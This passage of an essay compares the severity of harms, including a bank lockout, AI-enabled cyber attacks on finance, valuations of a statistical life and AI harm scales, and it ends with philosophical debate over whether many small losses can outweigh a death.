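- Operational contagion: one firm's failure stops other firms from working.
- Financial contagion: firms that are waiting for money cannot meet their own obligations.
- Loss of confidence: people move their money or stop trading because they no longer trust the system.

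Some research supports these mechanisms. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites one study in which an attack on a technology supplier disrupted payments and left banks short of ready money, and another that links cyber attacks on small banks to deposit withdrawals. Neither study examined effects on people's health.

A serious banking crisis could lead to deaths through unemployment and despair, but the evidence on recessions is mixed. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler estimated in *Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America* (2014) that the downturn after 2008 came with at least 10,000 additional suicides. Ruhm found in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) that total deaths in the United States tended to fall when unemployment rose, partly because fewer people died in traffic accidents. In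 both cases, people had lost jobs and income for months or years. A week without access to savings is a much smaller shock, and this research would apply only if it set off a wider crisis.

### Banks in the UK risk register

British officials have to combine all these effects when they grade a banking failure for the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Two of the register's four entries on the subject cover technological failures, one at a major retail bank and one at a financial market infrastructure. The other two cover attacks on the same kinds of target.

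The scenario for an attack on infrastructure is much worse than Lockout. In the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, a hostile state or criminal group disables a financial network and its backup for at least a week, followed by a few more weeks of partial outage. The attackers overwrite data, recovery could take months, and permanent loss of data is a strong possibility. The harm may then no longer be temporary, because a bank cannot restore balances if nobody can establish what they were. The retail version, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, is closer to Lockout. Customers cannot reach their accounts because the bank cannot recover its core systems in time.

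Officials do not publish separate grades for these attacks, but average them with attacks on power, transport and other infrastructure. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks* reported that this combined entry was rated "moderate" in 2023, with a likelihood of 5–25%. The UK Government's 2026 matrix puts cyber attacks in the same position. Averaging can hide a catastrophic scenario. For example, the "moderate" entry includes an attack that brings down the national grid, although total grid failure is rated catastrophic as a separate entry.

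The 2026 matrix labels risks only by number. The technological failures are probably 30a and 30b, because the failure of the national grid is 25a and the retail-bank failure came five places after it in the earlier numbering, which appears on a list from Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency-planning partnership. If so, both are moderate, and the likelihood is 1–5% for the retail-bank failure and more than 25% for the infrastructure failure. The Record gave the infrastructure failure the same likelihood in 2023.

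The register makes an accidental failure of financial infrastructure look more likely than a cyber attack, partly because it measures accidents over five years and attacks over two. If the chance is the same every year, 25% over five years for an accident is about 5.6% a year, while 5–25% over two years for an attack is roughly 2.5–13% a year. An attack could therefore be more likely than an accident in any given year.

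A "moderate" grade puts a bank failure at the same level that Release would get for its 60 deaths. The register is the only scale covered so far on which an outage like Lockout would probably get a higher grade than Crash, whose three deaths are "minor" if officials look at deaths alone. These grades do not settle the moral question of whether enough lockouts could outweigh a death.

In 2026 the government added an entry for a digital failure on the scale of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine reports that such a failure could shut down financial systems, emergency services, transport and communications, and that its impact could range from moderate to catastrophic. The loss of emergency services would threaten lives far more directly than the loss of financial systems.

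### The warnings about AI in 2026

Until recently, few groups had the skills to carry out the kind of attack the Cabinet Office describes. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into an attack. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners and claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

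The announcement came just before the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington, and dominated the agenda. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no governance framework for such models. The US Treasury secretary had already called in the heads of large Wall Street banks and the chair of the Federal Reserve to discuss the weaknesses Mythos had revealed. Most of the European officials and bankers had not been able to test the model. One banking executive said the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but it was too early to know.

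Later evidence has removed some of that uncertainty. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) collects it for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In hacking exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos passed 68.6% of those at expert level, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% a few weeks later. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, both models completed a full takeover in some of their ten attempts.

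Aldasoro and colleagues put the price of a full attack attempt at $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos and $50–$100 with some cheaper models, though a weaker model would presumably fail more often. They argue that the economics may favour attackers, who need only one way in, while a bank has to protect every system all the time. They also point out that a bank that finds a flaw in widely used software gets only part of the benefit from reporting it, so banks may search for flaws less than would be best for everyone.

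Defenders have the same tools and appear to be using them. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Reports of critical vulnerabilities across all software rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, though Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also depend on the size of the software industry and the number of people looking. Reporting a flaw can improve security if someone fixes it before an attacker uses it. The tests on simulated networks are better evidence of what the models can do, but they fall well short of an attack on a live bank with staff watching for intruders.

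Supervisors have already acted on the threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks. OODA Loop's *Top banking watchdogs issue stark warning over AI-driven cyber attacks* summarizes two European warnings. The ECB wrote to 110 lenders and gave them about four months to produce a plan against attacks that use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, warned that hackers could cheaply automate complex attacks while banks struggled with old systems and slow software updates. The consultancy Capco gives the deadline as 31 October 2026 and notes that the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk to make room for the work. In Britain, the trade body UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering tests in which AI-enabled attacks hit many firms at once and leave them little time to respond.

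### "Systemic" and "catastrophic"

The European regulators used the word "systemic", which is easy to confuse with "catastrophic". A harm is systemic if it spreads, or threatens to spread, through the financial system, whatever its final size. If the main payment network failed for an afternoon and every bank caught up overnight, the event would be systemic but far below the top of the British register. An airliner crash that kills 150 people is catastrophic on the FAA's scale but has almost no effect on the banks.

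The lockout described here is not systemic, because only one bank fails. According to Banco de España, Spain's central bank, for it to be systemic attackers would need to strike several banks, or a supplier that many of them share. The attacks would also have to be simultaneous, severe and prolonged enough to destroy confidence in an important part of the system, which isolated incidents are unlikely to do. Banco de España found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos and warned against alarmism, but it thought the time to prepare was limited. This is compatible with the ECB's warning, which was about what the models could make possible.

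A systemic failure could also become catastrophic on the British scale without killing many people. The highest economic band starts in the tens of billions of pounds. Britain produces roughly £8 billion of goods and services a day, so a payments failure that cut output by a tenth would cost £10 billion in about 12 days if none of the lost work was made up later. Much of it would be made up, since people who cannot buy a sofa this week often buy it next month. To reach that band, the failure would therefore probably have to last several weeks or set off a banking crisis that continued after payments were restored. Even then, officials would combine the economic score with six others. Nor would the score determine whether lost access to money counts as property damage under AI laws, which depends on the wording of those laws.

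## Putting deaths and money on one scale

To rank Lockout against Crash in money, someone has to put a price on three deaths. Many governments already put a price on a death when they decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 100,000 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average, one of them will die. A safety measure would remove the hazard, and each person would pay $142 for it. Together they would pay:

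- 100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million

That total is the value of a statistical life, the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that this value reflects what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their own risk. Nobody in the example has priced a particular person's life, because nobody knows who would have died.

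This conversion works only for small risks. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death usually doesn't have $14.2 million to avoid certain death. At the same rate, the 8 billion deaths in Extinction would cost about a thousand times what the world produces in a year.

The $142 matches current American practice. The latest figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. Britain's Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million, roughly a fifth as much. Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap. American estimates come mostly from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, while the British figure comes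 from a 1990s survey of fewer than 200 people. Officials have since updated the British figure for inflation and economic growth.

### Injuries and illness

The US transport department values injuries as fractions of a death. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* set the value of a life at $9.6 million. Under the department's method, a minor injury counts as 0.3% of a death and a critical one as 59.3%, or about $43,000 and $8.4 million at the current value of a life.

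Health researchers more often use disability-adjusted life years, which measure lost health in time. One such year is one lost year of healthy life, and the total for an event has two parts:

- Years lost to early death: the number of deaths × the years each victim would still have lived
- Years lost to ill health: the number of people affected × the severity of the condition, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death) × its duration in years

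If we again assume 40 lost years for each victim, Crash causes 120 disability-adjusted life years. A survivor who spent ten years with a condition of severity 0.2 would add two more.

Lockout scores zero unless it makes people ill. The Global Burden of Disease, the main international study that uses this measure, gives mild anxiety disorder a severity of 0.03. If 1% of the bank's two million customers had symptoms that bad for five days, the total would be about eight disability-adjusted life years. If every customer did, it would be about 820, nearly seven times the total for Crash. The result depends on whether five days of worry about money is comparable to a mild clinical disorder, and for most customers it probably isn't.

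### What the Environmental Protection Agency changed in 2026

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped calculating the money value of health benefits from reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles known as PM2.5. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) traced the change to an analysis for a rule on power plant emissions. In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the EPA would stop putting a money value on lives, which was correct only for rules on these pollutants. The agency had not renounced the value of a statistical life in general, and the transport department was still publishing its own figure in March.

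Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that avoided deaths from the two pollutants have provided most of the benefits of all federal regulations in recent decades. The Daily Beast (2026) put the EPA's value per life at roughly $11.7 million.

The EPA argued that its earlier estimates were too uncertain and that single figures had given the public a false impression of precision. It said it would keep quantifying emissions until it was confident enough to put a monetary value on their effects. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site, quoted its reply to critics: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact."

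Robinson objects that people can learn almost nothing about health from tonnes of emissions, and that leaving out a benefit encourages them to treat it as zero. Hubbell and Krupnick add that the EPA had for decades published ranges as well as single figures, and that its new analysis still counts costs in dollars but has only six lines on their uncertainty.

The old method could justify an earlier rule on fine particles despite a lot of uncertainty. According to Robinson, the EPA estimated that in 2032 the rule would prevent at least 2,000 deaths, cost about $590 million and produce benefits of over $22 billion. Preventing 2,000 deaths would alone justify the cost at any value of life above $295,000. Uncertainty about the value of a life could therefore hardly reverse the result, and uncertainty about the number of deaths prevented could do so only if the EPA had overestimated it many times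 over.

### The exchange rates in severity scales

Severity scales that have thresholds for both deaths and money seem to contain a price for a life too. Dividing the money threshold by the death threshold gives these rates:

| Scale | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| American military standard, top category | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
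| UK risk register (2023), top level | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |
| Survey of AI experts (2026), top level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey in the last row. Its dollar value per death is about 1/140 of the American value of a statistical life, which is $14.2 million. At the American value, a million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, and $100 billion would correspond to only about 7,000 deaths.

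The survey covers the whole world, where most people earn far less than Americans, but that could be only part of the explanation. A World Bank paper on road safety (2025) has formulas for estimating the value of a statistical life from a country's income per person. At the world's average income, roughly $13,000 a year, they give about $1 million. A value of $100,000 would fit a country where the average income is around $1,800.

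Saeri and colleagues set the money threshold separately from the threshold of one million deaths. They started with $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death, but a pilot test showed that this was too low because, by some estimates, current damage already exceeds it. They raised it to $100 billion, the minimum that earlier work on global catastrophic risks tended to use. The upper limit of the level below stayed at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. They also warn that the criteria at each level may not be equivalent. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

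### Whether the thresholds are prices

One objection to dividing one threshold by the other is that the military standard and SB 53 join their thresholds with "or". Meeting either one is enough, but that doesn't imply that the deaths and the financial loss are equally bad.

We can test this objection on SB 53. Suppose an incident caused by an AI system kills 49 people and does $900 million of property damage. At $20 million per death, the deaths would count for $980 million and the total would be $1.88 billion, well above the law's $1 billion threshold for damage. But the law applies separate thresholds to deaths and property damage, and this incident meets neither. A smaller incident that killed 51 people and damaged no property would qualify. The law therefore does not price a death at $20 million.

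The history of the military standard also supports the objection. Before the 2012 revision, the top category started at one death or a loss of $1 million. The revision raised the money threshold to $10 million but left the other at one death, so the implied price of a life rose tenfold without any change in how people valued a life.

The implied price of a death should also stay the same from one level to the next, but in the British register it rises. The lowest level starts at one death or £1 million, and the next four levels imply £1.1 million, £2.4 million, £5 million and £10 million per death, because the money bands grow tenfold at each step while the death bands grow about fivefold. The price falls in the survey's scale, which MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published in full. Its "substantial" level starts at one death or $1 million, and its top level starts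 at $100,000 per death.

The objection is mostly right, and nobody should cite these ratios as official values of a life. But the ratios still affect which events get the top grade. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 and caused about $125 billion of damage. That damage would make it catastrophic, the top level of the survey's scale, although its death toll alone would put it one level lower. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied, so an expert who answered "catastrophic" could have been thinking of a very expensive event that killed few people.

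### Six levels for harm from AI

One AI risk scale was meant to make deaths and money equivalent. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate the probability and severity of whole chains of events. Their scale has six Harm Severity Levels, each with a minimum for several kinds of harm:

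| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for at least a year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
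| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | A third world war |

The death thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start with 21, the eighth number, and multiply by the next number in the sequence at each step:

- 21
- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
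- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

After rounding, each result is the upper end of one level and the start of the next. The steps get larger because Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm from AI to spread through society in ways that can multiply it. They chose the starting point to produce practical levels, and the spacing is not based on data about how harm spreads. The top levels are also so broad that an event that killed 4 million people and one that killed 400 million would both be "extreme".

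Wisakanto and colleagues then translated the deaths into equally severe amounts of other harms. At the first three levels, they equate one death with $10 million, which is close to official American values, and with about 300 people being out of work for at least a year. This makes one lost job equivalent to roughly $33,000.

Two entries look like copying errors. Level 4 is listed as starting at $40 billion, but at $10 million per death it should start at $400 billion. The higher figure also fits the examples better, since Hurricane Katrina, which did $125 billion of damage, is an example for level 3. The unemployment figure for level 5 should be about a billion people. At level 6, $10 million per death would give $5,000 trillion. The listed figure is $400 trillion, which may be lower because the world does not have $5,000 trillion of wealth to lose.

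The scale has no exchange rate for other harms. Small trade sanctions after a diplomatic disagreement and the destruction of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest are at the same level as one death, and border skirmishes are at the same level as 20 deaths. These placements can be defended as rough judgments. The scale also has no separate row for injuries, so if an AI system blinded a thousand people without killing anyone, the harm would have to be rated by its monetary damage or by analogy.

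Ranked by deaths, Crash would be level 1, Release level 2 and Extinction level 6. Level 1 is called "marginal", although a weapons engineer would classify Crash's three deaths as catastrophic.

### Combining scores for different harms

Most serious events cause several kinds of harm, so assessors need a rule for combining the scores into one. The choice of rule can change how the events rank. Suppose officials score three events from 0 to 5 on four kinds of harm. The third event is a software error that wrongly stops thousands of people's benefits.

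| Event | Health | Money | Services | Rights | Highest | Average of harms present | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **5** | 3 | 6 |
| Factory fire | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **4** | 8 |
| Benefits error | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | **11** |

The explosion ranks worst by highest score, the fire by average score and the benefits error by the sum of its scores. If officials averaged over all four columns, including the zeros, they would get the same ranking as with the sum.

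Taking the highest score prevents minor harms from hiding a grave one. MIT FutureTech used this rule for harms of different kinds. Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar rule to summarise many scenarios, so that less serious ones do not dilute the worst. The disadvantage is that lower scores have no effect on the result, so the explosion would still score 5 if it also destroyed the local economy.

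An average can fall when an event gets worse. The explosion's small financial loss lowers its average across the harms present from 5 to 3. A sum avoids that problem but depends on how many categories the designers chose. If they split "rights" into privacy and discrimination, and the benefits error scored 3 on both, its total would rise to 14 even though no one suffered more. Both methods also treat the steps between levels as equal, which an ordinal scale does not justify.

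In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose using only the order of severity levels, because precise scores are often arbitrary. They cite earlier work in which curators of an AI incident database rated the severity of the same incident differently. Their index measures how unevenly harm is distributed across the ranks, and they compare it with an older index that uses the average rank. Ranks are easier to agree on than scores, but averaging them still assumes that the steps between ranks are equal.

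Another option is to keep the scores separate. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single number for an AI system loses important information, so their report card also shows risk separately for areas such as public health, the economy and infrastructure. An official can then see that one system mostly threatens jobs and another mostly lives, but still has to decide which to deal with first.

### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

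A risk matrix, which sorts risks into bands of severity and likelihood, can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose that losses range from zero to $100 million, and that a matrix has two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for loss, divided at $50 million. The matrix rates a risk as high if it is in both upper bands, medium if it is in one and low if it is in neither.

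- Risk A: a 65% chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $6.5 million, and the rating is medium.
- Risk B: a 40% chance of losing $35 million. The expected loss is $14 million, and the rating is low.

A manager who followed the grid would deal with A first, although B's expected loss is more than twice as large. Cox found that such errors are worst when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are rare, a common pattern. In those cases, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. He also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

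More bands make the errors smaller but do not remove them. Wisakanto and colleagues use a grid with six severity levels and nine likelihood levels, and give each combination a risk level from 0 to 9. A 90% chance of killing 19 people (about 17 expected deaths) is level 4, while a 2% chance of killing 20 people (0.4 expected deaths) is level 5. The view that large accidents deserve extra weight can't justify this ranking, because the second event would kill only one more person than the first.

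Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented AI accidents would imply more knowledge than anyone has. This is a good reason to use a matrix for a first look at hundreds of scenarios. But when assessors have usable estimates, as in the two examples here, multiplying them is safer than reading a rating off the grid.

### What money leaves out

The amount people would pay to avoid a risk depends partly on how much money they have. The World Bank formulas put the value of a statistical life at about $114,000 in a country where the average income is $2,000 a year, and at about $5.4 million, 47 times as much, in one where it is $80,000. Such figures can help a poor country decide how much of its own budget to spend on safer roads. But a company that used them to decide where to test a dangerous product would choose the poorest country available.

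Financial losses have the same problem. Losing $500 is an annoyance to someone with savings but may mean eviction for someone without them. The British Treasury's guidance lets officials correct for this by giving poorer people's losses more weight. Under its suggested formula, a pound lost by someone on half the typical income counts about two and a half times as much as one lost by someone on the typical income. A total without such weights will understate the harm an outage like Lockout does to the customers who suffer most.

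Violations of rights are harder to price. Vei and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk prediction system contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. The government could repay the money, but a refund does not reverse the discrimination the families suffered. Saeri and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale puts it at the same level as 1 to 99 deaths, a judgment that no market or survey of spending could confirm.

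These totals often omit psychological harm because it doesn't produce a bill. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate reported incidents, began with ten categories of harm. Its developers later added psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Even with 13 categories, the tracker misses harm that builds up across many events, such as gradual job loss, because it rates one incident at a time.

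### The price of Lockout and Crash

With these limits in mind, we can put a price on both cases. The calculation for Crash assumes that:

- each death counts for $14.2 million, whatever the victim's age or income;
- nobody else is injured;
- damage to property and the cost of the investigation are left out.

Crash then costs 3 × $14.2 million = $42.6 million.

Lockout needs more assumptions, and the money values among them are invented:

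- Each of the two million customers would pay $10 a day to avoid the inconvenience.
- One customer in a hundred suffers hardship worth another $500, for example because of a missed rent payment.
- Nobody dies, and no data leaks.
- Shops lose no sales overall, because customers buy the same things later.
- The bank's own costs, including repairs and fines, are left out.
- Losses to rich and poor customers have equal weight.

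The inconvenience comes to 2 million × 5 days × $10 = $100 million, and the hardship to 20,000 × $500 = $10 million. The total is $110 million, more than two and a half times the cost of Crash.

The ranking depends mainly on the figure of $10 a day for each customer's loss. Lockout and Crash would cost the same if the average customer's loss, including hardship, were $4.26 a day, or $21.30 over the five days. At the British value of about £2 million per death, Crash would cost £6 million, and Lockout would cost the same if the average loss were 60p a day. After its 2018 failure, TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, which equals the British value of about 16 deaths. That suggests 60p a day is a low estimate, although redress doesn't measure what customers would have paid to avoid the outage.

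Even a very small risk of death would add a lot to the cost of Lockout. If the outage killed one customer in a million, the two deaths would add $28.4 million.

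## Whether many small losses can outweigh a death

Measured in money, Lockout came out worse than Crash because its two million small losses added up to more than the three deaths in Crash. Comparing harms by adding them up across people is called aggregation, and philosophers disagree about whether it has limits. Many people feel that no number of declined bank cards could be as bad as a death, but this is hard to defend without giving up something else that seems just as obvious.

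### Headaches against a life

Full aggregation is the view that any harm can outweigh a death if enough people suffer it. Norcross (1997) defends it in *Comparing Harms*. He imagines a vast number of people whose mild headaches will last another hour unless someone kills one innocent person, and argues that the killing would be permissible for some finite number of headaches.

That conclusion combines a claim about which outcome is worse with a claim about what people may do. Norcross writes for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, so for him the second claim follows from the first. Other people can separate them. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that someone can think we should cure enough headaches rather than save a life without thinking that we may kill to cure them. Comparing severity requires only the claim about outcomes.

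Norcross's main evidence comes from driving. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, but it would make journeys slower, and most people deny that the government has a duty to impose it. They seem to accept that convenience for many can outweigh death for a few. Anyone who decides that the government does have this duty faces the same question about a limit of 40, then 30, and eventually a ban on private cars.

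Norcross considers eight possible differences between the speed limit case and the headache case and rejects them all. One is that nobody knows in advance whom a higher limit will kill. In reply, Norcross imagines a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York. It would be wrong to list the survivors and kill them, and no better to bomb the city without finding out who they were. Another possible difference is that a government with a high speed limit lets people die but does not kill them. Norcross replies with the example of Fred, who is rushing for a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Fred would kill nobody by walking on, but leaving the baby to drown seems about as wrong as killing someone to cure headaches.

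The comparison with driving still has a weakness, because each driver's trivial gains add up. A driver who saves five minutes a day for 50 years saves about 63 days. Adding up one person's small gains is much less controversial than adding up the gains of strangers. Someone could therefore accept the higher speed limit because each driver gets a substantial benefit for a small risk, while denying that headaches can outweigh a life.

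### The man in the transmitter room

The best-known case on the other side comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, while millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Scanlon concludes that we should help Jones at once, however many people are watching.

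If the game were interrupted, its 100 million viewers would lose about 2,850 years of viewing time in total. Scanlon considers this total irrelevant because nobody experiences it. Each viewer misses a quarter of an hour of football, which is a far less serious complaint than Jones's. On Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. The objections have to come from individuals, so the viewers cannot combine theirs.

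A strict ban on pooling creates a problem when the harms are equal. If one stranger is stranded on one rock and five on another, each of the six has the same complaint about drowning, so there seems to be no reason to save the five rather than the one. Scanlon originally used the extra people as a tie-breaker. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025), he calls his earlier thinking about aggregation "mistaken in several respects" and argues that a principle that lets a rescuer save the smaller group fails to take everyone's reasons into account.

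Scanlon's new account compares one person's reason for rejecting a principle with the reasons of everyone else. If there are two people on the second rock, the lone stranger's reason to want rescue balances the reason of one of them. The other person's reason is then unopposed, so the rescuer should save the two. The reasons can be balanced this way because they are all of the same kind. Scanlon says he has no general explanation of how the reasons of many people can together defeat one person's, so his change of mind does not commit him to leaving Jones on the floor.

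### A chain from death to a headache

Norcross also has an argument that does not depend on driving. Philosophers call it a spectrum argument, and it has three premises:

1. For any harm worse than a headache, there is a slightly lesser harm that is worse overall if enough people suffer it.
2. A finite number of these steps leads from death down to a mild headache.
3. When one harm is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first must also be worse than the third. Philosophers call this property transitivity.

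Norcross argues that enough headaches are worse than one death, using a chain of comparisons that runs from death through mutilation and other injuries to broken ankles, sprained ankles and finally headaches. Each step looks reasonable. For example, one broken ankle is worse than one sprain, but a thousand sprains seem worse than one broken ankle.

The argument shows that some number of headaches can outweigh a death, but that number may be enormous. If each step requires ten times as many victims as the one before, six steps lead to a million people, and 20 steps lead to a hundred billion billion, which is hundreds of millions of times the number of people who have ever lived. Someone can therefore accept all three premises and still think that no bank failure on Earth could inconvenience enough people to equal a death.

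Larry Temkin, building on an example by Stuart Rachels, uses a similar chain to argue that "worse than" is not transitive. As Norcross describes it, the chain starts with a very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture. The next life has four years of slightly milder torture, the one after that has eight years of something milder still, and so on. Each life seems worse than the one before. After 24 steps, the pain is no worse than a hangnail, though it lasts more than 32 million years, and that life seems better than the first.

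Norcross instead distrusts the judgment about the last life, because nobody can imagine 32 million years of anything. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as about 2.6 minutes out of an 80-year life, and a life with 2.6 minutes of torture does not seem so obviously worse than one with a permanent hangnail. Temkin suggests that a dozen steps might be enough, as they are to get from red to violet. The last life would then be 8,192 years long. Norcross sees no reason to think that pain is like colour in this respect.

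Giving up transitivity also creates a practical problem, which Norcross illustrates with a runaway trolley. The driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better. A severity scale would have the same problem, because nobody can sort harms into ordered levels if the ranking is circular.

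The remaining option is to reject the first premise somewhere in the chain. The most natural place to reject it is just below death, which would make one death worse than any number of lesser injuries. Norcross objects that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. People who find that absurd but still want to put Jones ahead of the football fans need another way to stop the chain.

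### Counting only serious enough losses

Horton (2021) observes in *Partial aggregation in ethics* that many people would let one person die to save enough others from paralysis, but not to spare any number of people a migraine. Limited aggregation is the attempt to justify both judgments. Mann (2026), who defends it, describes it as a middle ground on which weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one only when they are close enough to it in strength.

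Frances Kamm argued that some goods are irrelevant when much more is at stake for other people. Suppose we can save either Ann or Bill from death, and saving Bill would also cure Carol's sore throat. On Kamm's view, the sore throat should not even break the tie, because it would be an insult to Ann to lose her chance of rescue over it.

Voorhoeve (2014) turns the idea into a procedure in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*:

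1. Everyone who would benefit from help has a claim. It is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of claims that count, with each weighted by its strength.

The procedure needs a way to decide what is "strong enough". In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) proposes asking whether we could sympathise with a person who wanted to put her own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. We could probably sympathise with someone who wanted to avoid spending the rest of her life in bed, even if a stranger would die as a result. It is much harder to sympathise with someone who wanted a stranger to die so that her headache would go away. There will be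 borderline cases, such as the loss of a finger, as there are with most rules about seriousness.

Voorhoeve avoids the conclusion of the spectrum argument by denying that its step-by-step comparisons determine how the first and last harms compare. On Tomlin's assumptions, saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment, but mild impairment does not count against death at all. We should then save ten people from severe impairment rather than one from death, 100 from mild impairment rather than those ten, but the one from death rather than the 100.

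This is another circle, which Tomlin finds tolerable in a theory about whom to save, because the right choice can depend on which people are competing for help. Privitera (2017) disagrees, arguing in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve fails to solve two problems that come from choosing in circles. A severity scale needs a theory about which outcome is worse, and such a theory is less able to accept circles. Limited aggregation is therefore easier to use for deciding which of two disasters to prevent than for ranking all disasters by severity.

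### When the groups are mixed

Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have different things at stake. In his example, a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two groups. Group A has 100 people facing mild impairment, and Group B has ten people facing severe impairment. The crew heads for Group A because its claims are greater in total. Then it learns that Group A also includes someone who is dying.

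If the crew measures every claim against the strongest one present, the 100 mild impairments no longer count, because they are too minor compared with a death. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, which together outweigh it. The crew should turn the boat around, away from the dying person, because her claim is strong enough to exclude the mild impairments. Kamm and Voorhoeve often explain their view as a matter of respect for the person with the most to lose, but it is hard to see how this result could respect her.

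The crew could instead measure each claim only against those in the other group, but Tomlin uses a second example to show why this does not help. Suppose that Group A is one dying person and Group B is ten people facing severe impairment, just enough to outweigh the death. Now add one person facing a mild impairment to Group A and a billion such people to Group B. The one in Group A counts, because that claim competes with severe impairments, but the billion in Group B do not, because theirs compete with a death. The one extra person could therefore tip the decision towards Group A, even though Group B gained a billion people with the same problem.

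Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that any limited view faces a dilemma of this kind. The numbers from the lifeboat illustrate one side of it:

- 100 mild impairments outweigh nine severe ones.
- One death outweighs one severe impairment.
- If we combine the two winning groups and the two losing groups, we get one death and 100 mild impairments against ten severe ones. Measured against the strongest claim, the winners now lose.

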